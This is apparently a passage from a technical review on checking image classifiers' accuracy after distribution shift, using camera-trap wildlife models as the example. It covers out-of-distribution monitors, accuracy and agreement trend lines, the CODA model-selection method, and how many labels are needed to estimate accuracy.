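Their example uses photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle, made brighter in steps. The network's accuracy fell from 93.7% on the original images to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9% as brightness increased. There is no obvious point at which the images become "out of distribution". Suppose a monitor sees 1,000 original images and 1,000 at the first brighter level, and rejects exactly the brighter ones. It catches 196 errors but discards 804 correct answers, and it misses the 63 errors among the original images.

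Guérin and colleagues tested how common this problem is. They paired each of three standard image datasets with nine sets of out-of-distribution images: three with new classes, three with synthetic corruptions, and three with adversarial attacks. With two networks, this made 54 test cases. They then simulated a perfect detector, which rejected all the out-of-distribution images and no others, and counted how many of the network's errors it caught.

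Even with new classes, where the network can never be right, a perfect detector of unfamiliar images caught a median of less than 93% of errors. It caught a smaller share for corruptions and attacks, where it also rejected many correct answers. The ranking of six real monitors depended on whether they were tested on finding unfamiliar images or wrong answers. A buyer who chose a monitor by its out-of-distribution score could therefore get one that is worse at catching errors.

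The exact percentages would not carry over to a camera trap, because they depend on how many unfamiliar images the test contains. Suppose a classifier with a 6.3% error rate on familiar species processes 10,000 images, 500 of which show new species. It gets all 500 wrong, along with about 600 of the others. A perfect detector of new species would catch only 500 of these roughly 1,100 errors, or about 45%. At most sites, new species are rarer and the error rate is higher, so the detector would catch an even smaller share, which supports the argument more strongly than the original figures do.

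### Replies to the argument

Later papers mostly qualify this argument rather than dispute it. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) repeat it briefly in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, but they come from the same research group, so they add little independent support. They also say that designers should still list the possible kinds of unfamiliar input and test a monitor on each, because a monitor may catch errors from one cause and miss those from another. One of their examples is a pedestrian detector trained on summer images and then used on people in winter clothes. Removing image noise or switching to a backup camera would not help in that case.

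Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) reviewed the field independently in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* and still consider such detection crucial for safety. They disagree with Guérin and colleagues partly over what "out of distribution" means. Hodge and colleagues count an image as out of distribution if the model failed to learn that kind of image properly, even when the training set contained examples. This definition covers many of the errors that Guérin and colleagues say detectors miss. But it makes detection harder, because comparing a new image with the training images will not reveal what the model failed to learn from them.

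*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier, Guérin and colleagues, 2026) treats three kinds of monitor as complementary. The first checks whether the system is working in the conditions its designers intended, the second looks for images unlike the training set, and the third looks for signs that the model itself is failing. The paper applies them to detecting runways from a landing aircraft, but the first is also easy to apply to a camera trap. The operator can record whether the camera has moved, whether it uses infrared or white flash, and which months the training images cover. These records don't give an accuracy figure, but they identify obvious reasons to check the labels again.

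### Predicting accuracy from a trend

Another approach tries to estimate the accuracy itself. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) plotted the accuracy of many models on familiar images against their accuracy after a shift. The points often lay close to a straight line once the researchers had stretched both scales with the probit function Φ⁻¹, which converts a percentage into a position on the normal bell curve:

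Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = a · Φ⁻¹(familiar accuracy) + b

A model's accuracy on data like its training data predicts its accuracy on shifted data if the slope and intercept of the line relating the two are known. How well this works depends on the shift. For satellite images, the line explained 98% of the variation between models (R² = 0.984). For iWildCam, it explained 88% among models pretrained on ImageNet and only 54% among models trained from scratch.

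The trend did not hold in a test on tissue samples from a hospital absent from the training data. Models that were 95% accurate at the training hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% at the new one, so high accuracy at the training hospitals was almost useless for predicting accuracy at the new hospital.

*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that models with higher accuracy on data like their training set can have lower accuracy on data from elsewhere when the training labels contain errors and the images contain many irrelevant features. Camera-trap data has both wrong labels and misleading backgrounds, so this could happen there too, although the two accuracies rose together when measured on iWildCam.

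An operator also needs labels for the new images, because finding a and b requires measuring the accuracy of several models on them.

### Agreement between models

*Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) avoids this problem by replacing accuracy with agreement, the share of images to which two models give the same label, right or wrong. Agreement can be measured without hand-labeling any images.

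When neural networks' accuracy on new images plotted as a straight line against their accuracy on familiar images, the rate at which pairs of networks agreed did too, with nearly the same slope and intercept. An operator can therefore measure how often pairs of models agree on familiar and new images, fit a line to those rates, and use it to estimate a model's accuracy at the new site from its known accuracy on familiar images. Where agreement followed a line closely, these estimates were off by at most 2 percentage points on average.

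The method did not work well for camera traps. Baek and colleagues report the values of a and b for both lines, which makes it possible to calculate what each would predict for a model with 75% accuracy at home:

| Shift | Predicted from the accuracy line (needs labels) | Predicted from the agreement line (no labels) | R² of the agreement line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | 68% | 70% | 0.995 |
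| iWildCam, new cameras | 67% | 57% | 0.424 |

The two predictions differ by less than 2 points for the satellite images but by almost 10 for iWildCam, where individual models also lie well away from either line. The operator can at least see from the low R², without labels, that the agreement points do not form a line, in which case they should not trust the estimate.

Agreement between models can be a misleading sign of accuracy because models often make the same mistakes. Two classifiers trained on images with hardly any boar may both label every boar a deer, so they agree on every boar image despite being wrong.

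The method also needs several neural networks and labelled images from the original domain, and someone who has downloaded a single classifier may have neither.

### Choosing a model with a few labels

A few labels can be enough if the operator only needs to choose between existing models. Kay, Van Horn and colleagues (2025) present a method for this, CODA, in *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection*. They mention collections of wildlife models as one setting where this choice arises, but their 26 test tasks cover computer vision and language more broadly.

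CODA starts by combining all the models' predictions into a provisional label for each image. Comparing each model with these labels gives a rough estimate of its typical errors, such as how often it calls a boar a deer, and of the probability that it is the best model. CODA then asks a person to label the image that should reduce the uncertainty about the best model most:

expected gain = H(now) − Σ_c P(c) · H(after label c)

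H is the entropy of the probabilities that each model is best, which measures how uncertain the choice still is, and P(c) is the estimated probability that the image shows class c. If two models are equally likely to be best, H is 1 bit. An image that both models label the same does little to show which is better, so its expected gain is usually small. An image that one labels deer and the other boar is much more useful. After each new label, CODA updates its estimates and picks another image.

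CODA found a model within 1 percentage point of the best with fewer than 25 labels in more than half of the 26 tasks, and with fewer than 100 labels in more than 80% of them. It did better than the previous best method on 18 tasks. It can start badly if most of the models share an error, because the provisional labels will contain that error too. In real use, the operator cannot tell how close the chosen model is to the best one, since that requires labels for the whole set.

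CODA also doesn't show whether the chosen model is good enough, and the model's accuracy on the images CODA selects for labelling would be a misleading estimate. Suppose two models agree on 900 of 1,000 images, and 95% of those shared labels are right. On the other 100, the better model is right 60% of the time. Its accuracy across all 1,000 images is 91.5%, but a person who labelled only the disagreements would measure 60%. A related technique, active testing, corrects for this by giving less weight to images it was more likely to select. Kay and colleagues point out that such estimates vary widely until the person has labelled a substantial number of images.

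*Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* (2026) describes a shift in research from choosing which classifier to train to choosing which images to label when adapting a pretrained one. The usual methods select images that are varied or difficult for the model to classify. These may be the best images for training, but an operator needs a separate random sample to measure accuracy.

### How many labels an operator needs

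For a random sample of n images, the 95% margin of error is approximately

1.96 · √( p(1 − p) / n )

where p is the model's accuracy. If the model is right on 80% of 200 images, the margin is 1.96 · √(0.8 · 0.2 / 200) = 0.055, or about 5.5 percentage points. The true accuracy is then probably between 74.5% and 85.5%. Other sample sizes give these margins at the same accuracy:

| Labelled images | Margin of error |
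|---|---|
| 50 | 11.1 points |
| 100 | 7.8 points |
| 200 | 5.5 points |
| 400 | 3.9 points |
| 1,000 | 2.5 points |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many labels. For most projects, 200 labels is a reasonable start, because that is enough to tell an 80% accurate model from a 60% accurate one.

The formula holds only for independent images, and frames from the same burst are not independent. If the operator labels 20 bursts of ten nearly identical frames, the model will tend to get all ten frames in a burst right or all ten wrong. With a correlation of 0.8 between frames in a burst, those 200 images give about as much information as 24 independent ones, and the margin of error grows to 16 points. Labelling one random frame from each of 200 bursts avoids this problem.

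A random sample of 200 images also gives little information about accuracy on rare species. If 2% of the animals are pine martens, the sample will contain about four of them. The operator could label more of the images that the model calls "marten", but this would show only how often that label is right, not how many martens the model called something else. Similarly, someone checking a live re-ID system's alerts sees the false ones but not the people the system missed. To measure those misses, an operator could have volunteers walk past the cameras at known times.

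An operator can estimate the overall accuracy of a 40-camera network from 200 images drawn at random across all the cameras, but that is only about five images per camera, too few to identify the cameras where the model performs poorly. Because accuracy varied so much between cameras in StreamTrap, the operator should label more images at any camera where the first few results are poor or conditions have changed.

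Tracking accuracy over time takes more labels than measuring it once, because both of the measurements being compared contain error. With 200 new labels each month, the margin of error on the difference between two months is about 8 points. A fall from 80% to 60% would be obvious, but a fall from 80% to 75% could easily be chance. Detecting the smaller fall would take more than 500 labels a month. After recording the month's score, the operator can add the labeled images to the training set for the next update.
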